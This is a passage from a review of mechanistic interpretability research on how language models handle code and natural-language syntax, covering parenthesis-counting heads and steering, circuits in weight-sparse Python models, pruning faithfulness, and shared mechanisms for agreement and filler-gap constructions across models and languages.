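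To check for side effects, Rai and colleagues scaled up 20 heads and ran the models on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. CodeLlama fell from 30.48% to 29.87% and Pythia rose from 10.36% to 10.97%, a change of one problem each. Llama 2 rose from 11.58% to 17.07%, a gain of nine problems. They do not say whether missing parentheses had caused Llama 2's earlier failures on those nine. When they scaled up as many as 60 heads, CodeLlama and Pythia lost 1 to 1.5 points.

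They also tried the method on two-number arithmetic, scaling up 30 heads ranked by recall. Pythia's accuracy rose from 14.41% to 34.66% on multiplication and from 19.91% to 34.75% on division, but only from 0% to 2.5% on subtraction. GPT-2 XL improved only on division, by 4 points, and Llama 3 8B gained between 0.1 and 6 points. Amplifying existing heads evidently helps much less when a model lacks most of the ability.

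### Whether steering reveals a sound mechanism

This evidence is partly circular. Rai and colleagues selected heads because their outputs favour the right token, and multiplying such an output raises that token's score almost by definition. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) addresses a similar objection for heads that retrieve facts from a text. Its control heads add just as much to the right answer but read from irrelevant parts of the text, and removing them did about as little harm as removing random heads. A comparable control for parentheses would scale up heads that favour the right token without attending to the open call.

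Rai and colleagues also report no comparison with randomly chosen heads. Such a comparison matters because steering can work on those heads too. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) trained edits that made a 7-billion-parameter model answer more truthfully. Editing 16 random heads often worked as well as editing the 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness. When they edited only one head at a time, five of 24 randomly chosen heads were enough.

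RASTEER is less open to this objection because a single multiplier is far less able than a trained edit to create a behaviour that was not already there. It also stays closer to the model's normal range, since it at most doubles a head's output. By comparison, the two successful steering vectors examined in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) were 26 and 77 times as large as the natural change they were supposed to imitate.

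Another possibility is that the scaled heads push the model towards longer tokens. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) reports a similar effect when models wrote a wrong plus or minus sign in a long calculation. In Qwen-2.5-72B, two late layers push towards minus whatever the right sign is, much as L27H24 always pushes towards two parentheses. Subtracting a "minus" direction from Llama-3.3-70B corrected many wrong minus signs in determinant problems but also made 131 of the 138 correct ones wrong, because the direction controlled the sign regardless of which sign was right.

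RASTEER does better on this test, because the models still closed one and two parentheses correctly after steering. In GPT-2 XL, steering the same ten heads corrected the prompts that needed three parentheses and those that needed four, which a uniform push towards longer tokens would be less likely to achieve. A uniform push could still do so if the model already ranked the prompts in the right order but set its thresholds too low. Testing prompts with other counts, or with some parentheses already closed, would help rule this out.

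Even if the steering result is genuine, the ability to count seems to be spread over combinations of heads, so the result does not show that steering strengthened a single sound component. In GPT-2 Medium, only one head is accurate on four parentheses, and it is not accurate on any other count. By Rai and colleagues' own standard, this model has no sound mechanism for four, yet steering corrected it. GPT-2 Small also has one head that is accurate on four, and its heads have similar precision and recall, but steering failed there for reasons the researchers could not identify. In Pythia, steering either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%. Scores for individual heads therefore don't predict well which combinations will work.

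The scores are also less trustworthy for early layers, because direct logit attribution ignores what later components do to a head's output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in the first layer of a four-layer model that appears to favour "bottom" over "top". Six heads two layers later remove about 90% of its output, and its apparent contribution stays the same when the head is fed unrelated text. CodeLlama's list of accurate heads includes L0H0 and L1H6, which could be similar artifacts. L30H0 is less likely to be one, because only one layer follows it.

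No one has directly tested the claim that faulty components cause the errors. Rai and colleagues strengthened the reliable heads but did not weaken the unreliable ones. Miller, Rai and Yao had proposed suppressing heads such as L27H24. If the claim is right, this should improve accuracy on three and four parentheses.

It is also uncertain how far the explanation applies to mistakes in real programs. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial prompts may exaggerate the benefits of steering, and none of their models is recent. In April 2026, a user of the programmers' forum Clojurians (2026) complained that language models still mix up parentheses in Clojure, a language that nests them heavily, and use time and tokens trying to match them. Nobody has shown whether those errors also occur in models with an attention head that has the right count.

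## Quotes, nesting and variable types in weight-sparse code models

Many components contribute when CodeLlama closes parentheses, which makes the cause of its mistakes hard to isolate. Researchers can instead train a model with fewer connections to untangle. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. Some of the resulting circuits are small enough to draw in full.

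### Training with few connections

The models resemble GPT-2, and most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. After each update, the training procedure keeps only the largest entries of every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a dense model and reduces the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. Activations are also restricted, with about one in four allowed to be nonzero.

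The training data are Python programs written by versions of GPT-4, with 10 billion tokens of especially simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary code. The models have one dense part, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the latest token. The sparse weights therefore don't have to store common pairs of adjacent tokens.

In a weight-sparse transformer, unlike a dense one, individual coordinates of the residual stream have a special status, because rotating the space would turn a few nonzero weights into many. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates, which encourages representing each concept in a single coordinate.

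Gao and colleagues call these coordinates channels. A node is a neuron, a single channel of a head's queries, keys or values, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one residual channel and writes to another makes a circuit of 3 nodes and 2 edges. These nodes are much smaller than heads or whole MLPs, so the counts are not comparable with those for CodeLlama or Pythia-1B.

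### Twenty tasks and learned pruning

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a Python snippet. In 13 of them, the wrong choice would normally break Python's grammar. In the other seven, the program would still parse but would fail or do the wrong thing.

| What decides the answer | Number of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Python's grammar | 13 | Close a string with the kind of quote that opened it; close a list with "]" or "]]"; write "==" in a condition but "=" in an assignment |
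| Types, or what the code is for | 4 | Continue a variable with ".add" if it is a set or "+=" if it is a string; open a file for reading or writing, judging by its name |
| Repeating or inserting a variable name | 3 | Complete "self.x = " with "x"; complete "x, y = y, " with "x" |

To find a circuit, the researchers gave every node a switch and trained the switches by gradient descent to minimise both the loss on the task and the number of nodes left on. A node that is switched off is fixed at its average activation over the training data. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. This method found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by a gradient-based attribution score.

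The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller, averaged over the tasks, than those in a dense model with equal loss on ordinary code. The main measure of size is the number of edges, which favours sparse models somewhat, since the same nodes would have more connections in a dense model. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights predicted code better and had smaller circuits.

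Because the published comparison averages over tasks, it doesn't show whether the 13 grammatical tasks need smaller circuits than the rest. Gao and colleagues have released the pruned circuits, so others could check this. They describe three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each.

### Closing a string

In the first task, the model has to close a string with the same type of quote that opened it, so `('hello` needs a single quote and `("hello` needs a double quote. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

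The first-layer MLP writes to two residual channels at the opening quote. The first channel is positive for either kind of quote, so it marks where the string began. The second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first channel as its key and the second as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so at the last token the head attends to the opening quote and copies the second channel's sign. A positive value raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises the score of a closing single quote. Gemma 2B also uses the sign of a single quantity to encode whether a subject is singular or plural.

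Several tests support this account. The circuit still does the task almost perfectly when everything outside it is held at its average. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that deleting the circuit's few edges makes the model fail. Throughout the training data, one of the nodes is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, although Gao and colleagues picked it as an especially clear example. Treating the query as constant is a slight simplification. Over the whole training distribution, it raised the loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.00015 when they removed the query altogether.

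All the test strings open right after a round bracket, so that the bracket and quote form a single token. The circuit may therefore not handle strings that open elsewhere, such as in an assignment.

### Averaging instead of counting

The second task is to close a flat list with "]" and a nested one with "]]". The circuit for this task comes from a model with about 400 million parameters, most of them zero, which OpenAI released as *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*.

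The embedding of "[" writes to three residual channels, and a head in layer 2 sums these into one value channel, which acts as a detector of opening brackets. The head's query is close to zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to all tokens so far and outputs the detector's average over the context. Gao and colleagues call the channel that receives this average the list depth.

A head in layer 4 turns the average into a yes-or-no answer by using it as a query. It has an attention sink, a learned term in the softmax that absorbs attention when no token scores highly. If a single token competed with the sink, it would get about 5% of the attention when it scored 3 points below the sink and about 95% when it scored 3 points above. The head therefore outputs almost nothing in a flat list and a strong signal for "]]" in a nested one.

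The model makes predictable mistakes because it uses an average instead of a count. In this example with invented numbers, the detector is 1 at each "[" and 0 elsewhere, and the model writes "]]" if the average exceeds 0.075.

| Input | Tokens | Opening brackets | Average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 20 | 1 | 0.050 | "]", correct |
| Nested list | 20 | 2 | 0.100 | "]]", correct |
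| Long nested list | 40 | 2 | 0.050 | "]", wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray "[" | 22 | 2 | 0.091 | "]]", wrong |

The real model makes both mistakes. An unmatched bracket in a code comment led it to close a flat list twice, and in long nested lists it wrote only one closing bracket. The second failure occurred in the complete model, not just the pruned circuit, and closely tracked the drop in the depth channel's activation. Gao and colleagues predicted these weaknesses from the circuit and then confirmed them, which is stronger evidence for the circuit than a good score on prompts like those used to find it.

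Dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists, so they may compute the same kind of average. The shared failure is only indirect evidence, since dense models could fail for other reasons.

The two-layer design for Dyck languages also starts from an average, but it subtracts closing brackets. The published account of the sparse circuit mentions no part that does this. In "[[1, 2], [3, 4", three brackets have opened but only two are still open. Telling flat lists from nested ones doesn't require that distinction, so training on this task puts little pressure on the model to count the brackets still open, let alone keep a stack.

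The simplified drawing of this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. To produce it, the researchers removed the layer 3 attention, which writes nearly the same signal to the depth channel as layer 2 does, and a late MLP that processes the result further. They rescaled two activations to compensate. To test whether the layer 3 signal was redundant, they replaced it with a multiple of the layer 2 signal throughout the training data. This raised the loss by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they set the layer 3 signal to zero.

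### Tracking a variable's type

In the third task, which concerns meaning, the code defines a variable named "current" either as a set, with "current = set()", or as an empty string. When "current" appears again, the model must continue with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. Both continuations are grammatical Python, so the model has to use the variable's type to choose the right one.

The variable's name and type are on different tokens, so a head that attended to the earlier "current" would retrieve the name but not the type. The model solves this by copying twice. A head in layer 4, which attends to recent tokens, copies the name "current" onto the token for the set or the empty string. A head in layer 6 then uses the name to attend to that token and copies the type to the position where the model predicts the next token.

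The circuit covers only the version of the task where the variable is always called "current". A separate task uses varying names, and the model might need more channels there to distinguish them.

That second version also shows why Gao and colleagues replaced activations with averages over the training data instead of patching between minimal pairs. The two programs in a pair use the same variable name, so patching misses the step that copies it. In early experiments, patching gave better scores but less satisfactory circuits.

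### How fully the three circuits are understood

Gao and colleagues also counted all the edges connecting each circuit's main components to the rest of the network. If a component has few other connections, someone might find its circuit by reading the weights, without knowing the task.

| | Closing a string | Nesting depth | Variable type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main components | 2 neurons, 1 query-key pair, 1 value channel | 6 channels | 4 query and key channels, 3 value channels |
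| Edges to the rest of the network | 41 | 283, plus 1,217 for omitted parts | 100 |
| Researchers' confidence in the explanation | Confident | Reasonably confident | Believe it is right, but only a partial account |
| Traceable without task data | Probably | Unlikely | Perhaps not |

The string circuit is clearly the cleanest, using 9 of its components' 41 edges. The nesting circuit is also syntactic, but it has nearly three times as many outside edges as the variable-type circuit, or 15 times as many with the omitted parts included, so the differences between circuits don't simply follow the division between syntax and meaning. The nesting explanation is still better tested than the variable-type one, because it predicted the model's errors. Closing a string may be easy mainly because it requires copying one fact from one place.

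### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuit

A search that rewards small size and low loss can produce a circuit that works differently from the model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) trained two-layer sparse models on simple English stories and repeated the pruning on three tasks. Drori measured size in nodes instead of edges, and the sparse models' circuits were still smaller than the dense model's on two tasks. On the third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a narrower margin.

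The circuits looked readable but often misrepresented the model. In one test, Drori pruned the model for a nonsensical rule in which the word after a phrase like "when rita went to the woods," should be "when" if the name is a woman's and "is" if it is a man's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed this rule more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to have learned it. The circuit for the sensible version, where the next word should be "she" or "he", had about 10 nodes.

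Some parts also behaved differently once the rest of the model was pruned. A head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every word in the pruned model. The circuit still worked because the head's value channels were active almost only on names. In the pruned model, one node indicated whether the first name was female, but it carried no such information at the same position in the full model.

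The most worrying result is that pruned circuits can fail on new inputs that the full model handles well. In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun has to match the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences where the two names differ in gender, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the resulting circuits got these same-gender sentences almost entirely wrong.

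Normalisation explains part of the problem. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and the last normalisation step then magnifies what is left, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori held the normalisation at its original scale, the circuits became much larger but did not consistently behave better on new sentences.

Drori set the removed nodes to zero after finding that this usually gave smaller circuits. He suspects that replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might be more faithful, but the pronoun task then needed about 100 nodes. The criticism applies most strongly to circuits known only by their size and score, including those for most of the 20 Python tasks. It applies less to the nesting circuit, which correctly predicted how the unpruned model fails.

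### Reading one weight at a time

One way to avoid this problem is to start from individual weights instead of a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, took single nonzero MLP weights and looked for a short rule describing where in ordinary text each one matters.

They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write up to 100 short Python functions that could pick out those places. Each function f was then scored by restoring the weight only where f is true:

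recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_∅ − L₀)

Here L₀ is the model's normal loss, L_∅ is the loss with the weight set to zero everywhere, and L_f is the loss with the weight restored only where f is true. Restoring the weight only where f is false gives a second recovery value, which should be low. The score is the smaller of the first recovery value and 1 minus the second. A weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 0.75 and f is true for at most half of all tokens.

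In an invented example, the loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. Restoring the weight only where f is true lowers the loss to 2.001, so recovery is 1 − 0.001/0.010 = 0.9. Restoring it only where f is false lowers the loss to 2.009, a recovery of 0.1. The score is 0.9, and the weight passes.

Many functions fit only the text they were written for, so the researchers tested each one again on ten new samples. In the sparse Python model of Gao and colleagues, 15.0% of the sampled weights passed reliably, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Drori's story models allow a fairer comparison because they share an architecture, while the first two models differ in much besides sparsity. The rate was 9.6% in Drori's sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. Using a different language model to write the functions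 changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change how the four models ranked.

Some of the rules are syntactic. One weight in the Python model matters at the keywords "import" and "from" and almost nowhere else. Another keeps the model from closing a string too early. No function that used only the current token could describe this second weight (the best score was −0.98), because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the functions could also use the eight preceding tokens, the score rose to 0.83.

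Most of the rules are much more local than that, and few depend on more than two or three neighbouring tokens. None tracks a state, such as the number of open brackets, over a long stretch of code. Weights that do this would count as uninterpretable even if they had a clear role, so the method is poorly suited to studying the mechanisms behind the difficult parts of syntax. It also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

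### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for block multiplication are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect sparse models to become as capable as the leading models, and the value of the circuits found in sparse models depends on how much researchers can learn from them about dense models.

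To connect sparse and dense models, they trained sparse models alongside an existing four-layer dense model. Linear maps called bridges translate between the two models' activations before every attention block and MLP. During training, they also ran mixtures of the two models, with the early layers of one feeding the later layers of the other, and penalised predictions that differed from the dense model's.

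A researcher can then change one readable channel in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense one. When Gao and colleagues switched the quote-type channel from double to single, the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. They also tested a channel that distinguishes lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which end in a colon, from other lines. Changing it after "return True" made the dense model more likely to write a colon, though the effect was weaker. The dense model evidently has directions that correspond to these channels, but steering along them does not show that it computes the answer by the same steps as the sparse model.

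Other evidence suggests that the steps often differ. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 that was trained further to make its attention sparse. On two tasks, indirect object identification and comparing numbers, its most important heads overlapped only partly with those of the original model, though more than expected by chance.

An alternative that takes less compute is to rewrite the weights of an existing model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a dense weight matrix W by a product AB of two sparse matrices. Each coordinate between A and B connects a few inputs to a few outputs, much like a neuron in a sparse model. At equal accuracy, this method produced circuits with fewer connections than transcoders did, while using less than 1% of the training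 data. It also worked on single matrices of a model with 27 billion parameters.

In one of their four test tasks, the model continues a function's documentation with the name of the next argument. If the function is defined as "area(width, height, unit)" and the documentation has covered "width" and "height", the next name is "unit". In 2023, Heimersheim and Janiak traced a circuit for this docstring task in a four-layer attention-only transformer. The order of the arguments determines the answer, as a rule of syntax would, but a wrong name would not be a syntax error because Python does not check the contents of documentation. The task is therefore more like copying a variable's name than closing a bracket.

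Features for code correctness are even further from syntax. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, gave Gemma 2 2B short Python problems and counted a solution as correct if it passed three tests. They then looked for autoencoder features whose activation just before the model began its answer predicted whether the answer would be correct.

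The feature that best predicted correct code promotes formatting tokens, but only 36% of the solutions it flagged as correct were correct. The feature that best predicted errors promotes words like "None" and words in other languages. It flagged 98.5% of the wrong solutions, and 70.3% of the solutions it flagged were wrong, which gives an F1 score of 0.82. But if about 70% of all solutions are wrong, flagging all of them gives the same score. Both features scored only about 0.6 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

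A third feature, chosen for steering, also promotes spaces, tabs and comments. Strengthening it corrected 4% of the wrong solutions and broke 15% of the right ones. Removing its direction from the model's weights broke 84% of the right ones, compared with 19% for an unrelated feature. After this feature's direction was removed, the model often wrote only comments or nothing, so the feature seems to help the model produce code at all. None of these results isolates grammar, since a grammatical program can still fail its tests.

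## Whether one mechanism serves several constructions and languages

Researchers usually search for a circuit on one task, such as subject-verb agreement, so the result doesn't show whether the same parts also serve other tasks. In English, a determiner must also match its noun ("these boys"), and in anaphor agreement a reflexive pronoun must match the noun it refers to ("the boys hurt themselves"). A model could handle these with the parts it uses for verbs, or it could learn each one separately.

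Two tasks share units if the same heads, neurons or coordinates matter for both. They share a direction if a direction learned on one task also controls the output on the other, which can happen even when different heads write to that direction. They share an algorithm if the model follows the same steps in both, even if different components carry them out. In Pythia-1B, the main head for verb agreement changed during training while the broad algorithm stayed the same, so the same algorithm can run on different units. One unit can also do different jobs on different inputs, so finding shared units isn't enough to show that two tasks share an algorithm.

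### Overlapping units for agreement

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, made a broad search for shared units. They ran seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 English phenomena. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other is not. The units are the coordinates of the residual stream after each layer. For every coordinate, the researchers took the absolute value at the last token of each sentence and computed Welch's t statistic:

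t = (mean(G) − mean(U)) / √(s(G)²/n + s(U)²/n)

Here G stands for the grammatical sentences, U for the ungrammatical ones, s for the standard deviation and n for the number of sentences in each group. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of coordinates with the highest t.

When the researchers split the pairs for each phenomenon in half and selected coordinates on each half, the two sets shared 63% to 95% of their members, depending on the phenomenon. Two random sets of this size would share 1%.

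BLiMP contains several tests of each type of agreement. The units selected for two tests of the same type overlapped by an average of 69% for determiner-noun agreement, 40% for subject-verb agreement and 23% for anaphor agreement. The average overlap between different types of agreement was only 15 to 23%, but this was higher than the 6 to 8% between agreement and other phenomena. No coordinate in any model made the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, though one in Gemma 3 4B did so for 52.

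The researchers also ablated the selected units and tested the model on other sentence pairs for the same phenomenon. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Ablation | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units, set to zero | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1% of units, set to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 5% of units, set to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| 1% of units, set to an average | 7.9 | 5.8 |

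The selected units matter more in every row, but the margin is only two or three points in the last two rows. The average in the last row is also unusual because it is a single number computed over all units in all layers. The effect also varies widely between models. Zeroing 1% of units lowered the score of Gemma 3 4B by 20.9 points and that of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model by 0.8.

In each ablation, Kryvosheieva and colleagues removed the units for one phenomenon and tested the model on that same phenomenon. They did not remove just the units shared by verb and pronoun agreement to see whether both suffer. They acknowledge that further interventions are needed to establish how much the shared units matter.

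### Large activations and unexpected words

When units are selected by activation difference, using a t statistic largely prevents a few massive activations from dominating the comparison whatever the task, because it divides the difference by the spread. With 1,000 sentences in each group, a unit that averages 50 on grammatical sentences and 49 on ungrammatical ones, with a standard deviation of 10, has a t of about 2.2. A unit with averages of 0.50 and 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has the same t.

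A control experiment supports this answer. Kryvosheieva and colleagues took only grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical" and selected units again. The overlap between the units selected from the two halves of the data fell to 1.03%, about the level of chance. It would have stayed high if the method kept selecting the same large units regardless of the labels.

The objection is still partly valid for the ablations. The researchers chose the comparison units at random, without matching them for size, and zeroing a large coordinate removes more from the stream than zeroing a small one.

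The selected units may also be reacting to unexpected words rather than helping to work out the right form, because the model has already read the wrong verb or pronoun by the last token. To test this, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, making the sentences odd in meaning but still grammatical. The units that distinguished these sentences from the originals had a 13.3% overlap with the agreement units. The researchers conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax, since the types of agreement overlap somewhat more with each other. But 13.3% is close to the lowest overlap between types of agreement, and well above the 6 to 8% overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. A good part of what the types of agreement share may therefore be a reaction to unexpected words.

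### Separate circuits in GPT-2

*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* found much less sharing between verbs and pronouns in GPT-2. Its method takes one attention or MLP block, at the last token before the verb or pronoun, and learns which columns of the block's weight matrices to keep. Training rewards a selection if the block's output is similar for any two singular nouns and different for a singular and a plural one. It also penalises every column kept, so the result should be a small circuit that computes number. The researchers then ablate that circuit in the full model.

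In GPT-2 Small, the attention block in layer 6 contains one circuit for the grammatical number of the subject and another for that of the noun "themselves" refers to. Ablating either circuit clearly lowers accuracy on its own task, including on sentences with two distractors when the search for the circuit used sentences with one. Ablating random columns does not have this effect. The two circuits overlap very little, although heads 0, 3 and 7 seem to be the most important for both.

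GPT-2 Medium also has a pronoun circuit in layer 7's attention block, but the search found no single circuit for subject-verb agreement in this model.

An earlier step, computing a noun's number, is easier to disrupt. In phrases like "the farmer near the parents", researchers found a circuit that computes the number of the distractor, "parents", in the first MLP of GPT-2 Small and the second MLP of GPT-2 Medium. Removing it reduced agreement with the subject, "farmer", nearly to chance. The same weights therefore compute number for nouns in both roles, which is causal evidence of shared units. Testing pronouns after the same ablation would show whether anaphor agreement also depends on these weights.

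The two studies are compatible because one counts shared coordinates of the residual stream and the other counts shared weights. Suppose one set of weights computes the subject's number, another computes the number of the pronoun's antecedent, and both add their results to the same coordinate. A search over coordinates would find complete overlap, while a search over weights would find none. The studies also measured the model at different points, one after the whole sentence and the other just before the word that has to agree.

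The penalty on size could make the GPT-2 circuits look more separate than they are. If two sets of columns carry the same information, the search can reduce the penalty by dropping one of them, and the choice may be arbitrary. Running the search several times on the same task would show how much overlap to expect when the mechanism is identical.

### How the filler-gap transfer test works

When Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched attention and MLP outputs separately, they found most agreement units in the MLPs and most units for filler-gap dependencies in attention. In "What did she buy?", "what" is the object of "buy" but comes at the front of the sentence. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "buy" the gap. Many constructions have this structure, and most linguistic theories treat it as the same phenomenon in all of them.

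Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether language models use a shared mechanism for different filler-gap constructions. They studied seven constructions in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. For embedded questions, one minimal pair is "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man liked". In the first, the filler "who" is the object of "liked", so a full stop should follow, while the second still needs an object, such as "him".

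For each layer and word position, they ran distributed alignment search on pairs from one construction to learn a single direction a that switches the prediction from "him" to a full stop. If b is the model's vector for the sentence without a filler and s is its vector for the sentence with one, the patched vector is

b + (s·a − b·a)a

For example, let a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (1, 2) and s = (4, 3). Then s·a is 4.8 and b·a is 2.2. The difference is 2.6, so the patch adds 2.6a to b, which gives (2.56, 4.08).

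The transfer test then applies a, with no further training, to another construction. Clefts are one example, with "It was the boy that the man liked" as the version that has a filler and "It was clear that the man liked" as the version without. The score is the logarithm of the change in relative odds:

score = log( p(him)/p(.) before the patch × p(.)/p(him) after it )

If the patch lowers the probability of "him" from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises that of the full stop from 0.1 to 0.5, the score is log(6 × 5), or about 3.4. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing.

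In another version, the researchers trained the direction on all the constructions except one and tested it on the one left out. In single-clause sentences, these directions scored significantly higher on the left-out construction than on two controls, at every position. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other was a choice between a full stop and "him" that depended on whether the verb takes an object, as in "ran" and "liked". A direction that merely promoted full stops would have done well on this second control too. The results are good evidence that the constructions share a direction.

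### Animacy, frequency and clause boundaries

The direction captures more than fillers and gaps. Transfer was weaker when the training sentences were about people ("who") and the test sentences about things ("what"), or the reverse. At the verb, the researchers' statistical model gives an average score of about 11.2 when animacy matches and 6.9 when it doesn't. Including the test construction in the training data made no significant difference there. Grammatical theory predicts roughly the opposite, since a who-question and a what-question have the same structure. Part of the effect may come from the output words, because most of the sentences about people call for "him" where those about things call for "it".

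Transfer also depends on which two constructions are involved. Directions learned from common constructions tended to work on others, and rare constructions tended to respond to directions learned from others. But directions from relative clauses transferred poorly, although these were the most frequent construction in the researchers' sample of web text. Topicalization ("Actually, the boy the man liked") was also an exception, since it was among the rarest constructions and responded little to directions from the others.

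A filler can also be several clauses away from its gap, as in "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". Directions found in single-clause sentences kept working through "nurse", while the sentence still looks like it has a single clause. They largely failed at "said" and worked again only near the final verb. A general mechanism for fillers would have to represent "who" throughout the sentence, perhaps in a different form in the middle.

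Desai and Nair (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller scale in *Filling in the Mechanisms*. Their model has the GPT-2 Small architecture and was trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by about age 12. They trained directions on ordinary questions and on topicalization. The table shows the scores after 100 million tokens.

| Direction trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
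|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Topicalization | 7.8 | 9.8 |

Each direction scores well over half as high as one trained on the test construction itself, so even this model has a partly shared representation. Matching animacy helped here too. The rare construction transferred better to the common one than the reverse, which is the opposite of what Desai and Nair had expected. Punctuation may be a confound, since a question mark must follow the questions and a full stop must follow the topicalized sentences.

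The effect appeared late compared with children's sensitivity to these dependencies, which they show at around 18 months. Scores were only around 3 after 10 million tokens, which corresponds to the input of a child between two and five, and passed 8 after about 50 million.

### Which heads carry the filler

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) object to the filler-gap study on the grounds that a shared direction doesn't identify the components that write to it, and that a trained direction may fit only the words and templates used in training. They tested the second objection in Pythia-1B with new vocabulary and new templates. The learned directions failed to generalise, but activation patching, which involves no training, gave much the same results on both sets of sentences.

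In all seven constructions, patching also identified L7H5, L7H6 and L9H2 as the heads that contribute most to carrying information about the filler to the final verb. Early MLPs process the filler before this step, and later MLPs turn the information into a prediction. This is causal evidence that the constructions use the same units and, because the steps also occur in the same order, broadly the same algorithm.

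Kumon and Yanaka did not always find shared components with this method. They also studied "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context, such as a negation ("No student has liked any"), a question or a conditional. The important components varied across eight such contexts. The researchers suggest that these words depend on both structure and meaning, and that the balance differs between contexts.

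Multiplying the outputs of the three heads by up to 1.5 generally improved Pythia-1B's accuracy on BLiMP's filler-gap sentences, or left it unchanged where it was already near maximum. It improved subject-verb agreement only when a phrase containing a distractor came between subject and verb, so the heads may help with long-distance structure in general. The model's main agreement head, L13H7, is not one of the three. One of them, L7H5, also belongs to the model's bracket-matching circuit, where it helps identify the type of the open bracket. This overlap could be a coincidence, since three heads chosen at random from the model's 128 would include at least one of the five that identify bracket types about 11% of the time. Nobody has tested whether L7H5 does the same job in both tasks.

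### Across languages

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) was an early causal test of whether languages share neurons for subject-verb agreement. It covered English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish in XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts the next word, and in a multilingual version of BERT. The researchers replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its value from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number, then compared the 30 neurons with the largest effects for each construction and language.

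Within a language, many of these neurons served several constructions, though largely distinct sets handled subjects next to the verb and subjects separated from it. Far fewer neurons were shared between two languages. That overlap was still significant in XGLM, but mostly not in multilingual BERT, where two random sets of 30 neurons would share at least one only 8.6% of the time. In XGLM, the English and French sets overlapped no more for the same construction than for different ones, so the shared neurons may handle agreement in general. In English, the agreement neurons had almost no overlap with those that affect plausible word pairs such as "red apple". This is a clearer separation from meaning than Kryvosheieva and colleagues found, perhaps because Mueller and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on the verb.

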